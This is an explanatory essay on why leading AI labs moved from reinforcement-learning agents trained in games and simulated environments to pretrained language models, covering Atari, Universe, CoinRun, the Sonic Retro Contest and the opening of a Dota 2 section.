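# Why the AI research frontier shifted from game-playing agents to pretrained language models

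## Two ways to train a general system

In the 2010s and early 2020s, artificial intelligence researchers pursued two main ways of building a general system, one that can handle many different tasks. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. Language-model pretraining trains a system to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. From about 2015 to 2019, two leading laboratories, DeepMind in London (which Google bought in 2014) and OpenAI in San Francisco, put much of their effort into RL agents that played games or acted in simulated worlds. By 2023 both had moved to large pretrained language models, and RL then returned largely as a way to train those models further.

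Both methods train a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Each training step calculates how a small change to each weight would alter a measure of the network's success or error, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that improves the measure. This is repeated many times. The methods differ in where the examples and the measure come from.

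### The reinforcement-learning loop

Pong, a table-tennis game for the Atari 2600 console, is simple enough to show the whole procedure. Each player moves a paddle up or down one side of the screen and scores when the ball gets past the other player. At every time step, the agent receives an observation, in this case the screen image. It chooses an action using its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions. The environment, here software that imitates the console, carries out the action and returns a new image and a reward. The reward is +1 if the opponent has just missed the ball, −1 if the agent has, and 0 otherwise. This loop repeats until one side has 21 points, and the complete game is called an episode.

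The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the episode, not at the next step alone. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the DeepMind work that brought this loop together with modern neural networks, define the return from time t as

R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

up to the end of the game, where r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, for instance, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today.

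The agent gets no signal during training that identifies the correct move. The point arrives many frames after the move that won it, and the moves in between may have made no difference. Policy gradients are one family of methods that handle this problem, though crudely. The agent plays a batch of games with some randomness in its moves, and training then makes every move from the games it won a little more likely and every move from the games it lost a little less likely. This makes a good move in a lost game less likely, but over thousands of games good moves appear more often in wins, so on average training makes them more likely.

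Mnih and colleagues used a different method, Q-learning, in which the network estimates the return from each available action, assuming the agent plays as well as possible afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action on the next screen. The network also estimates that value, so the training targets change as it learns.

The training data also change as the agent's behaviour changes. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent that prefers to move left. Samples from the left-hand side then dominate its training, and it can learn little about the rest of the screen. If it starts to prefer moving right, samples from the right dominate instead. The researchers warn that this feedback can trap the network in a poor strategy or make learning diverge. They therefore stored the last million frames of play and trained on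 random draws from that store, so that each update mixed old behaviour with new. They also had the agent choose moves at random, always at first and then, after a million frames, one time in ten. These measures make learning more stable, but they can't provide data on situations the agent has never reached.

The results made the approach look general. The system used one network design and almost identical settings across seven games, and it learned only from pixels and score changes. It averaged 168 points at Breakout, compared with 31 for an expert human player. At Q\*bert it averaged 1,952 against the human's 18,900, and the researchers attributed such failures to the need for strategies that extend over long stretches of time. However, although the learning procedure carried over from game to game, a new network was trained from scratch for each one.

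### Next-token prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. In a simplified example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

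Training compares this forecast with what the text contains. The measure is the cross-entropy loss, which in its general form is

L = −Σ y(w)·log p(w)

summed over every word w in the vocabulary, where p is the model's probability and y is the correct one. Since the text has exactly one next word, y equals 1 for that word and 0 for all others, and the sum collapses to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came. If that word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. Had it been "that", the loss would have been about 2.53. Certainty in the right word would bring the loss to zero. Training averages the loss over all positions in a batch of text and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

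Predicting the next word needs no human labels because the text already contains the answers. "So long and thanks for all" provides five words to predict, starting with "long" from "So", then "and" from "So long", and ending with "all". An image classifier of the early 2010s needed people to label each photograph as a cat or a dog, whereas a language model can train on any web page or novel as it is.

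In Jurafsky and Martin's account, the training procedure discards the model's guess after each prediction and continues from the true text. A bad guess raises the loss but doesn't affect which sentence comes next. A poor model and an excellent one can therefore train on the same corpus, and there is no counterpart to the Pong agent stuck at the bottom of the screen.

Training a model only to predict the next word may produce general abilities, because good prediction draws on knowledge of whatever the text is about. To complete "The square root of 4 is", a model needs some arithmetic, and to name the author of *A Room of One's Own* it needs a fact about literature. The model also learns biases in the text, such as following "The professor said that" with "he". Many tasks can be written as text for the model to continue. To judge whether a remark is favourable, one can write the remark, add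 "The sentiment of the sentence is:", and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word.

Most such models use a transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. It relates the words of a passage to one another through attention, a learned weighting of how much each word matters to each other word. Unlike earlier recurrent networks, it does not have to read the words one after another, so training runs in parallel and takes much less time.

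### The two methods side by side

| | RL in games | Language pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | The agent's own play, which changes as the policy changes | A fixed body of text that people wrote for other purposes |
| Source of the training signal | Reward from the environment, often rare and late | The actual next token, at every position |
| A finished system on a new task | Usually poor without further training | Often a usable attempt from an instruction or a few examples |
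| Cost of adding a task | An environment, a reward and another training run | A written prompt, or a labelled dataset where prompting falls short |

The lower half of the table concerns transfer, which means using what a system learned on one task to do or learn another. The evidence for game-playing agents is discouraging, even when the tasks are very similar. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a game in which a program can generate any number of levels, to train agents on some levels and test them on others. The agents overfitted, or became too specialised to their training levels, even when the training set was surprisingly large. The researchers write that an agent that has mastered ten levels of a video game often fails catastrophically on the eleventh.

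In the later study *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games in ways that should make them easier, or at least no harder, such as stopping the traffic in a road-crossing game or removing enemies. In their Pong variant, the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. This should not affect a player who watches the ball. But the normal opponent follows the ball up and down, and agents had learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, so they played far worse when the paddle stopped.

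Roughly 130 people took part in the same study, each practising one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes before moving on to the altered version. Human scores rose on 13 of the games. The agents had trained for 200 million frames, which is about 39 days of play at the console's 60 frames a second. Even IMPALA, the sturdiest of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, and the other deep-learning agents did worse. (IMPALA still averaged above the human expert level across the wider set of variants, so a large drop doesn't always mean bad play.)

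The comparison with human players favors the humans in one respect. Kumaran and Hassabis, two DeepMind researchers, point out in *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) that a newcomer to Breakout already knows how to bounce a ball off a wall. The Atari agent had only pixels, controls and a score. People drew on a lifetime's knowledge during their ten minutes of practice, while the agent trained for 39 days from scratch, and the difference in training time suggests how much that knowledge helps.

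In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They tested it by putting a new task into the prompt, typically with 10 to 100 worked examples, without changing its weights. The usual alternative, fine-tuning, continues training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. Few-shot prompting mostly gave weaker results than fine-tuning at the time, though it matched or beat fine-tuning on some tests. It was attractive because, once the model had been pretrained, trying another task took a few minutes of writing, whereas a game-playing agent would have needed a new simulator, a scoring rule and millions of frames of practice.

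It is less clear how much of this is transfer in a strong sense. Brown and colleagues leave open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. Jurafsky and Martin report that examples with wrong answers can still improve a model's performance, and they think examples help mainly by showing the task and the form of the answer. That suggests recognition plays at least some part. The difference may hardly matter to a user if the training text was broad enough to contain something like the task.

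The difference in breadth also makes it harder to judge RL itself. The Atari agents learned one game each, while GPT-3 learned from a large sample of the web. Brown and colleagues warn that pretrained language models can also pick up spurious patterns when fine-tuned on a narrow dataset, a problem similar to the one with the paddle in Pong. Game agents may therefore be brittle less because they learned by reward than because they learned in very narrow environments. In CoinRun, agents overfitted to large sets of levels, so somewhat more variety was not enough, but that result doesn't show what vastly more variety would have done.

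### Landmarks and the question

DeepMind's first Atari results appeared in December 2013, a year after the image-recognition network AlexNet. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that AlexNet's success came before the step to learning joystick actions directly from pixels. The fuller Atari work followed in February 2015. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and released ChatGPT, a language model that anyone could talk to, in November 2022. Reasoning models, which are language models trained further with RL to work through a problem at length before answering, began to appear in late 2024.

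Language pretraining reached broad usefulness before game-playing agents did, which needs explaining. An RL agent learns to act, and because its reward comes from the environment, it can become better than any person, as the Breakout score shows. A language model is trained only to predict the next word of human writing, and there is no obvious reason for it to surpass the people who wrote that text. The order also raises the question of whether the bet on agents in games was wrong or only early.

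The account given by Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its first years, suggests that the bet was partly wrong and partly too early. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that the years of RL on games were a "misstep". He had doubted at the time that games would lead to a system able to do, say, an accountant's work. If that was the problem, the bet was wrong, because skill at games doesn't carry over to such work. But Karpathy's own project had an agent operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, which is much closer to office work, and by his account it got nowhere either. An agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never completes a task, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. (If a task takes ten correct choices in a row with four options at each, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts.) He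 says agents of the same type now work far better because developers build them on top of language models, which suggests that the bet was made too early.

Patel objected that animals make sense of the world without labels and without first reading the internet, and asked why a machine shouldn't do the same. Karpathy replied that a zebra runs within minutes of its birth, an ability evolution must have built in, and he called pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for that inheritance. Patel was not fully persuaded, since evolution seems to pass on a way of learning more than knowledge. Not everyone accepts that text has to come first. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, has cofounded Oak Lab, a company whose goal, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, is to build agents that learn continually from their own experience "rather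 than from us".

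## The case for agents in games and simulated worlds, 2010 to 2017

DeepMind began from the view that a machine should learn from its own experience. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded the company in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. In a conversation at Stanford (transcribed in McDowell, 2026), Hassabis recalled that their business plan had two steps, which were to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The first step meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of a human mind. The plan confused investors. It also required an account of intelligence, and Legg had already helped to write one.

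### Intelligence as success in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter compared definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Such a definition needs a way to tell the agent what its goal is. Legg and Hutter thought that explaining the goal in words assumed too much about the agent, since explanation doesn't get far even with a dog. They used a reward signal instead, much as a trainer uses treats, and this gave them the RL loop. In their example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they favour heads, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change its guess. Legg and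 Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, wrote that practically any problem fits this framework, "from playing a game of chess to writing an award-winning novel".

The formula for an agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that turns the history of observations, rewards and actions so far into a next action.
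- E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the total. Each extra bit of program halves the weight.

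The weights favour agents that prefer simple explanations. After 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent agent expects 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and predicts 58. The weights also penalise specialists. Suppose one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10. An agent that earns the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. An agent that earns a tenth of the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.0125, nearly 13 times as much. For this reason Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off. Deep Blue can only play chess, and it would need reprogramming if someone changed the rules, whereas Kasparov would still be a strong player.

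Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence covers learning as well as existing skill, because the agent, π, acts on its whole history. They attribute the ability to solve a hard problem immediately to experience, and see intelligence as how quickly an agent adapts. By that standard, DeepMind's Atari system was direct progress towards general intelligence, even though it needed a new network for each game.

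The generality that Legg and Hutter's measure rewards is demanding, but perhaps the wrong kind. Most computable environments have nothing to do with the human world, so knowledge of that world adds little to an agent's total score. Legg and Hutter concede that a human might not score especially high, since much of the brain specialises in handling human senses. A user who wants help with ordinary work would care much more about performance in a small subset of these environments.

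The formula is also impossible to compute exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Veness approximated it by testing agents in environments made from randomly generated programs, written in a language of eight basic symbols plus an instruction for randomness. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the formula still works as a measure if E is restricted to a smaller set of environments, such as a set of games.

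### The brain as a guide

Legg and Hutter's definition sets a target without giving a practical way to reach it. The agent with the highest possible score, Hutter's theoretical AIXI, is uncomputable. Hassabis looked to the brain for a method. He said in The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010) that it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". He wanted to learn the brain's algorithms and had little interest in copying its wiring, which he thought was at least 50 years from producing AGI.

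*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) made the case at length for drawing on neuroscience in AI research. According to the summary in Fast Forward Labs' *Neuroscience-inspired AI* (2017), the paper argues that the brain proves human-level general intelligence is possible, and that biology can guide the search for it because few designs in a vast space of possibilities work.

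Taking the brain as a guide favours agents, since animals learn by moving about and acting, mostly without language. Hassabis's doctoral research offered similar support, because it suggested that imagination depends on stored experience. In her introduction to the Stanford conversation, Jennifer Aaker recounts his finding that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, lost the ability to imagine rich scenes as well as to recall the past. But the brain is evidence only that one route to intelligence exists, not that it is the quickest route for a machine, and Hassabis himself expected silicon to need different implementations.

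### The grounding argument

DeepMind's founders rejected language, an obvious alternative starting point. Their business plan listed the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" among "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses", according to UX Magazine's *The Infinity Machine*, an extract from Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book.

Hassabis's objection concerned grounding, the connection between symbols such as words and the things in the world they refer to. An AI system of the 1990s might store the sentence "A dog has legs" in a database, but it could not tell which pixels in a picture of a dog were the legs. Adding more sentences would only connect words to other words, so the link to the world had to come from perception and action. Hassabis used to ask himself how much someone would know after reading all of Wikipedia. He thought they would know a lot, but probably not that a dropped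 glass smashes, and that they could not imagine how heavy the glass feels if they had never lifted anything. He was drawing on a neuroscience theory that fully perceiving the world requires acting in it.

He also doubted that text could cover enough of human behaviour. He would have estimated the range of possible behaviour at something like 10^50 bits, far more than anyone could write down.

Hassabis gave Mallaby this account after ChatGPT's release, and by then he thought he had misjudged the matter, so he may have simplified it in hindsight. But the 2010 interview supports it, because he said there that machine learning had no good way to get from perception to abstract information, such as how heavy something is.

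The argument was strong against hand-written databases. Its strength against learning from very large amounts of text depends on whether it claims that text lacks the information or that a reader without experience can't use the information properly. People often write about breaking glasses, so the glass is a poor example of information that text lacks. The feeling of weight is a better example for the second claim, but a system might answer questions about weight correctly without ever having that feeling. The argument is therefore more convincing for a robot than for a system that works entirely in text.

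Hassabis thought the necessary experience could come from a robot body or a game-like simulation. Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, has defended the simulated option. In the college's *Living in a virtual world*, he argues that common sense rests on concepts such as solidity, containers and motion, which children often grasp before the age of two. An agent could encounter these in a virtual world of rooms, boxes and walls. This argument supports three-dimensional simulations with realistic physics much better than it supports Atari, because objects in Pong have no weight and the Atari agent had no words to connect to its experience.

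### Why games, and why the bet looked good

Games also had practical advantages. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that they are self-contained, have clear objectives, and let a learner practise safely many times. People also design them to be challenging, often as small models of real situations. In O'Reilly's *Demis Hassabis*, a chapter of *Architects of Intelligence*, he calls games "just our training domain" for general algorithms.

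Results on Atari games and Go made game-playing agents a reasonable bet. Before the Atari work, by Hassabis's account, researchers had used RL mostly on toy problems such as small grid worlds, and nobody knew whether it would scale. DeepMind's agent had to work from about 20,000 pixels, and for months it could not win a single point at Pong. With money running out, Hassabis wondered whether the company was 10 or 20 years too early. Then the agent won a point, and later whole games, and the same learning method worked across different Atari games. Go was a harder test because its best players rely on patterns and intuition that programmers had failed to turn into rules. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, which showed that a learning system could handle such a game. It also found strategies that people had missed in more than 2,000 years of play, which showed that learning could go beyond human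 knowledge. No language system of the time offered comparable evidence that learning could generalize across tasks or exceed what people knew.

Researchers had already considered text prediction as a path to intelligence. In 2007 Legg and Hutter discussed Matthew Mahoney's proposal to replace the Turing test with a test of text compression. In the Turing test, a machine must pass for human in conversation. Compression is mathematically equivalent to prediction, since a program that predicts the next character well can store it in fewer bits. The best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while human predictions corresponded to about 1. Legg and Hutter accepted that a program able to compress dialogue extremely well could also pass a Turing test. But they reported a doubt that a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general-purpose AI. They also preferred tests in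 which the agent has to act, because success in the real world requires being "more than an insightful spectator".

Language still looked weak in February 2016, when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its research, wrote to Elon Musk, one of its backers, that "we're also doing pretty badly with language right now". OpenAI (2024) released the email during a legal dispute with Musk. Sutskever also listed transfer and unsupervised learning (learning from data without labels) as unsolved problems, though he expected progress. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017), in *AI and Neuroscience*, counted translation between languages among the field's recent successes. Translation was useful, but it gave little sign of a general system.

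### Self-play

On 12 June 2017 Sutskever sent an update to Musk and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder. One section was headed "Self play as a key path to AGI". In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Sutskever claimed that this always gives the agent opponents of the right difficulty, and that a game with simple rules can require immensely complex strategies.

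When an agent is rewarded only for winning, it learns more from an opponent of equal skill. If it wins one game in a hundred against an expert, nearly every game ends the same way, and each result carries only about 0.08 bits of information on average. Against an equal opponent it wins half the time, and each result carries a full bit. DeepMind's Pong agent had this problem when it kept losing 21–0 to the console's built-in player. If it had played a copy of itself, each side would have won some points. A copy also improves whenever the agent does, so the two stay evenly matched. Sutskever compared this to a group of children, who find one another's company challenging, and said that the same would hold for a group of superintelligences.

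Sutskever described the complexity that comes from simple rules as "something out of nothing". People have to write the rules, but they don't have to supply strategies or collect examples of good play. Legg and Hutter had drawn a related distinction between the complexity of an environment and its difficulty. An environment with elaborate behaviour is easy if every action earns the full reward, and a problem is hard when even its simplest good solution is complex. Go is very difficult, but its rules are short, so simulating it takes little compute.

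Sutskever concluded that agents in self-play must become more and more intelligent "without bound", but that doesn't follow for every game. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses draw every time and have nothing left to learn. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent can cycle through the same moves, switching to paper to beat its old self and then to scissors to beat the new one. Even in a complex game, self-play trains the agent only against the kinds of opponent it produces. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 had beaten a tester who ranked among North America's top 30 players in one-on-one matches. He said people could still exploit the bot by "playing weirdly", though each further day of training made this harder.

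### When skill at a game would carry over

Self-play could explain how an agent becomes extremely good at a game. For self-play to lead to AGI, the agent's skill also has to be useful outside the game, and whether it is depends on the game.

Competition pushes an agent to win, but the agent may not use the ability researchers want unless winning requires it. Chess seemed to demand general reasoning until Deep Blue showed that very fast search was enough. Some Atari agents also found a shortcut in Pong, judging the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

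The game must also share structure with the later task. Legg and Veness faced a version of this problem in choosing how to generate test environments. A very simple programming language produces mostly small abstract puzzles, like those in an IQ test. Ideally, they wrote, the environments would resemble the real world, with each challenge as likely to appear as it is in life, but such a generator is far harder to build. A compromise might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. Sutskever's June email describes a project of this kind, in which simulated ant-shaped robots wrestled to develop dexterity. Real robots also have to deal with balance and momentum, so some of that skill might carry over to them, while it is much harder to see how learning Go would help with a task like preparing a tax return.

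AlphaGo did lead to something outside games. Hassabis says that DeepMind's work on predicting the shapes of proteins applied some of the same approaches, using learned estimates of which options were promising to guide a search through a huge number of possibilities. DeepMind's researchers carried over that idea, but not the skill the Go network had learned.

Language would be even harder to learn from a game. OpenAI was training groups of agents to develop their own language, and Sutskever said only that they were doing "stuff". The agents' words would have the grounding Hassabis wanted, since the agents would use them to act. But the words could refer only to things in the simulation, and someone would still have to connect them to English.

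Finally, the agent needs enough variety in training to separate general skills from the quirks of one game. The natural test is whether an experienced agent learns a new game in fewer episodes than a beginner. OpenAI had a project on this, "rapid learning of new games", but according to the June email, "we're not where we want to be". A month later Sutskever listed transfer among the key ideas still missing for AGI. His example was teaching a system to count, then to multiply, then to solve word problems. He expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they had enough computing power, and to search for them in "a competitive multiagent simulation".

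## Environment platforms and large game projects, 2016 to 2019

Sutskever's plan to find general algorithms in simulation required many simulations and the computing power to run them. Between 2016 and 2019, OpenAI and DeepMind tried two versions of this plan. One was to build large collections of environments, hoping that an agent with wide experience would learn new tasks quickly. The other was to train on a single very hard game at a scale nobody had attempted before.

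### Gym and its neighbours

OpenAI released Gym in April 2016. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) explains that the field needed good benchmarks for comparing algorithms. Gym brought together earlier benchmark collections, including the Atari games and a set of continuous-control tasks, and a website showed how users' agents had scored on each task.

Gym's interface reduces the loop from Pong to two commands. A program calls `reset` to start an episode, then calls `step` with each action. Each `step` returns the new observation, the reward, a flag that marks the end of the episode and extra information. An algorithm written for one environment can then run on another with little rewriting. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes the maintained successor to Gym, calls the original the de facto standard for deep RL research.

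OpenAI wanted Gym to measure intelligence as well. In its June 2016 technical goals, it proposed scoring how well an agent could "achieve its user's intended goal in a wide range of environments" (OpenAI, 2016). This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, except that the goal is the user's. OpenAI planned for a single agent to work across games, robotics and language tasks, which required every environment to use the same kind of observation and action. Gym's environments didn't meet this requirement. A Pong agent picks from a handful of joystick moves, while a simulated robot needs a force for each joint, so a network built for one can't be used directly for the other.

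Other platforms offered fewer but richer environments. DeepMind Lab, built on the engine of the shooting game Quake III Arena, puts an agent in three-dimensional mazes where it sees only what is in front of it and has to remember where it has been. Microsoft's Project Malmo uses Minecraft, a game in which players dig, build and craft with blocks. Both are closer than Atari games to the rooms and boxes Shanahan had in mind. In August 2017 DeepMind and the games company Blizzard released an environment for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map they can only partly see. The release included recordings of human matches and seven mini-games that isolate skills such as gathering minerals. DeepMind's first agents managed some of the mini-games but made little progress on the full game.

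### Universe

OpenAI released *Universe*, its most ambitious platform, on 5 December 2016. OpenAI objected that researchers trained each agent from scratch, so it had to "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials". It proposed training one agent on a wide range of tasks, so that the agent might develop knowledge of the world and strategies it could reuse to master an unfamiliar environment quickly. OpenAI said that such an agent would be a major step towards general intelligence.

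The launch release had about a thousand environments, most of them small Flash games that run in a web browser. OpenAI had also secured permission to use commercial games such as Portal. *OpenAI Rolls Out Virtual World, Google Opens DeepMind Lab* (Kaufman, 2016) reported that OpenAI hoped to add Malmo and DeepMind Lab as well. Jack Clark, who handled communications for the project, argued from the effort it had taken that the new battleground was "environments and computation, rather than static datasets" (*OpenAI reveals its Universe, DeepMind figures out catastrophic forgetting*, Clark, 2016), contrary to the common view that data was the crucial input for AI.

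Universe solved the problem of mismatched inputs by copying the way people use computers. A person operates a spreadsheet and a racing game through the same screen, keyboard and mouse, so the agent got those too. Each program ran on a server, packaged with everything it needed, and the agent controlled it through VNC, a standard system for operating a computer remotely. One turn of the loop went like this:

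1. The program draws a frame, and the server compresses it and sends it to the agent. Over the public internet this took about 110 milliseconds.
2. The agent's network chooses an action, which took about 10 milliseconds.
3. The agent sends a key press or a mouse movement, which took about 30 milliseconds to have an effect.
4. Meanwhile, another program on the server reads the score from the screen and sends it to the agent through a separate channel as the reward.

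Universe did not need access to a program's source code, so almost any software could in principle become an environment. However, its programs kept running while the agent chose an action, which made learning harder. An ordinary Atari emulator pauses until the agent chooses, so the action applies to the screen the agent has just seen. In Universe, with a delay of 150 milliseconds, a game running at 60 frames a second advanced nine frames before the action took effect, and the delay varied with the network. The same action on the same screen could therefore succeed once and fail the next time, for reasons the agent could not observe.

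Running in real time also limited how much experience agents could gather. An emulator can run Atari games far faster than a person plays them, but a browser game runs at a fixed speed, so the only way to get more data is to run more copies. For the online game slither.io, OpenAI typically had one agent control 32 copies at five frames a second, or 160 decisions a second. At that rate, ten million decisions take more than 17 hours. OpenAI could have used more frames per second but kept the rate low because the algorithms of the time struggled when an action's consequences came many steps later. Each full screen also had nearly 800,000 pixels, whereas DeepMind shrank each Atari frame to 84 by 84, or about 7,000 pixels, before feeding it to its network.

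OpenAI tested whether an agent could learn under these conditions by training one on Pong at four times normal speed. Within an hour it scored +17 out of a possible +21. People scored only −11 on the same version because the ball moved too fast for them. Agents also learned several racing games. These results show that agents could learn games of quick reaction despite the lag, but they don't measure whether practice on one game helped with another.

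Rewards were much scarcer than software. OpenAI had looked through more than 30,000 Flash games and guessed that ten times as many existed. Of the 1,000 it released, only 100 had a reward. The Atari emulator lets researchers read the score directly from the game's memory, but every Flash game stores its score differently, so OpenAI trained a separate neural network to read the digits off the screen despite odd fonts and moving backgrounds. A misread digit would have produced a false reward. The method also worked only for programs that display a score. OpenAI suggested that agents might one day edit photographs or design buildings, but software for those jobs doesn't display one.

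OpenAI promised a benchmark for transfer within weeks. It hoped to repeat the history of ImageNet, an image-recognition test on which error rates had fallen from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. OpenAI did run a public test of transfer in 2018, but it used Gym Retro, having by then deprecated Universe in its favour. Gym Retro runs old console games in emulators on the researcher's own machine. The game pauses until the agent acts, runs faster than real time and stores its score in a known place in memory. But the switch meant giving up the original idea behind Universe, because an emulator for old consoles can't open a web browser.

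### Web pages as environments

Universe also included Mini World of Bits, a set of browser tasks that OpenAI developed with Karpathy, Percy Liang of Stanford University and several others. It had 80 small web pages, each with a task that ranged from clicking a particular button to replying to a contact in a simulated email program. OpenAI compared it to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that beginners use to test image classifiers, and expected methods that mastered it to work on full websites too. OpenAI had also begun on more realistic tasks. In one, the agent received the details of a flight and had to find it on a copy of a booking site, recorded so that the agent wouldn't book hundreds of real flights.

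Karpathy later judged this project too early because rewards were so rare. For example, a button 100 pixels wide and 40 high covers about one two-hundredth of a Universe screen. An agent clicking at random would need nearly eight million attempts, on average, to hit three such buttons in the right order, and would learn nothing until it did. In Pong, by contrast, an agent that improves slightly loses by fewer points, so it can learn before it wins a game.

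OpenAI's launch report supports his view. RL failed on some browser tasks because the agent could not find the reward, but OpenAI could solve them by behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to copy recordings of people doing the task. The agents could evidently operate a web page once they had seen roughly what to do. OpenAI already recommended starting from human demonstrations and then switching to RL.

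Karpathy went further, telling Patel that the early agents lacked "this power of representation in the neural network" and that a developer has to get it from pretraining before adding anything else. Demonstrations of one task supply a policy for that task, whereas a representation in Karpathy's sense would let the agent treat a button marked "Send" much like one marked "Submit" on a page it had never seen, because it already knew what the words meant. The Universe results show that starting from human demonstrations helped, but they can't show that a more general starting point would have been enough, because no such model existed to try.

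Universe is weak evidence about the value of broad training, because lag, missing rewards and hopelessly difficult exploration prevented researchers from finding out whether an agent trained on a thousand tasks would learn the next one faster.

### Two cleaner tests of transfer

OpenAI's Retro Contest, which ran from April to June 2018, addressed that question on a smaller scale. It used the Sonic the Hedgehog games, in which a character runs through each level from left to right past enemies, loops and pits. Entrants could train an agent for as long as they liked on a published set of levels. OpenAI then tested the agent on levels it had never seen, where it could keep learning for one million time steps, or about 18 hours of play. The score was the agent's average over that period, so quick learning counted as well as final skill. An agent earned up to 9,000 points for getting to the end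 of a level and up to 1,000 more for speed.

The benchmark that OpenAI published with the contest had 47 training levels and 11 test levels, and it allows a direct comparison between agents with and without earlier experience:

| Player | Average score on the test levels |
|---|---|
| PPO, a policy-gradient method, from scratch | 1,489 |
| Rainbow, a Q-learning method, from scratch | 2,749 |
| Rainbow after practice on the training levels | 2,969 |
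| PPO after practice on the training levels | 3,128 |
| People | 7,438 |

Practice on the 47 training levels more than doubled PPO's score, so some learning did transfer to the test levels. But the best agent with practice scored only about 14% higher than the best agent without it. Among agents without practice, switching from PPO to Rainbow raised the score almost as much as practice raised PPO's. Human players had two hours on the training levels and one hour on each test level, and they scored more than twice as much as any agent. They also knew before they started that spikes hurt and that springs throw the player upwards.

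Of the 923 teams that registered, 229 submitted an agent. The winner scored 4,692 out of a possible 10,000 on the contest's own secret levels, where OpenAI's version of PPO with practice had scored 4,070. Two months of work by outside teams had therefore raised the score by about 15%, to less than half of the maximum. The transfer was also of an easy kind, between levels of the same series of games with the same character and controls.

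One possible explanation is that 47 levels are too few. CoinRun could test this because it can generate unlimited levels. The agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the far end, which is the only reward. Cobbe and colleagues used training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. Agents overfitted badly below about 4,000 levels, and even at 16,000 they did worse on new levels than on those they had trained on. They did best on new levels when they trained on an unlimited supply. Larger networks also narrowed the gap, as did standard remedies for overfitting such as randomly changing the colours of the image.

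CoinRun makes the failure look less like a defect of RL itself. With enough variety in training, agents learned by trial and error to play unfamiliar levels. But this took thousands of levels of one simple game, and the agents learned only to play CoinRun. A program can generate endless CoinRun levels because its author knows what makes a level valid. Nobody could write a similar generator for office work, or for the range of tasks that Universe had tried to gather from existing software. Training on a wide range of tasks therefore remained a plausible route to generality, but OpenAI had no practical way to supply those tasks.

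### Dota 2

The projects on single games had fewer such problems because they needed only one environment and one set of rewards. Brockman says that choosing Dota 2 was his idea. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and a match lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI's system made a decision every fourth frame, or roughly 20,000 per match, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. Each player sees only part of the map, and an early choice may decide the result half an hour later.

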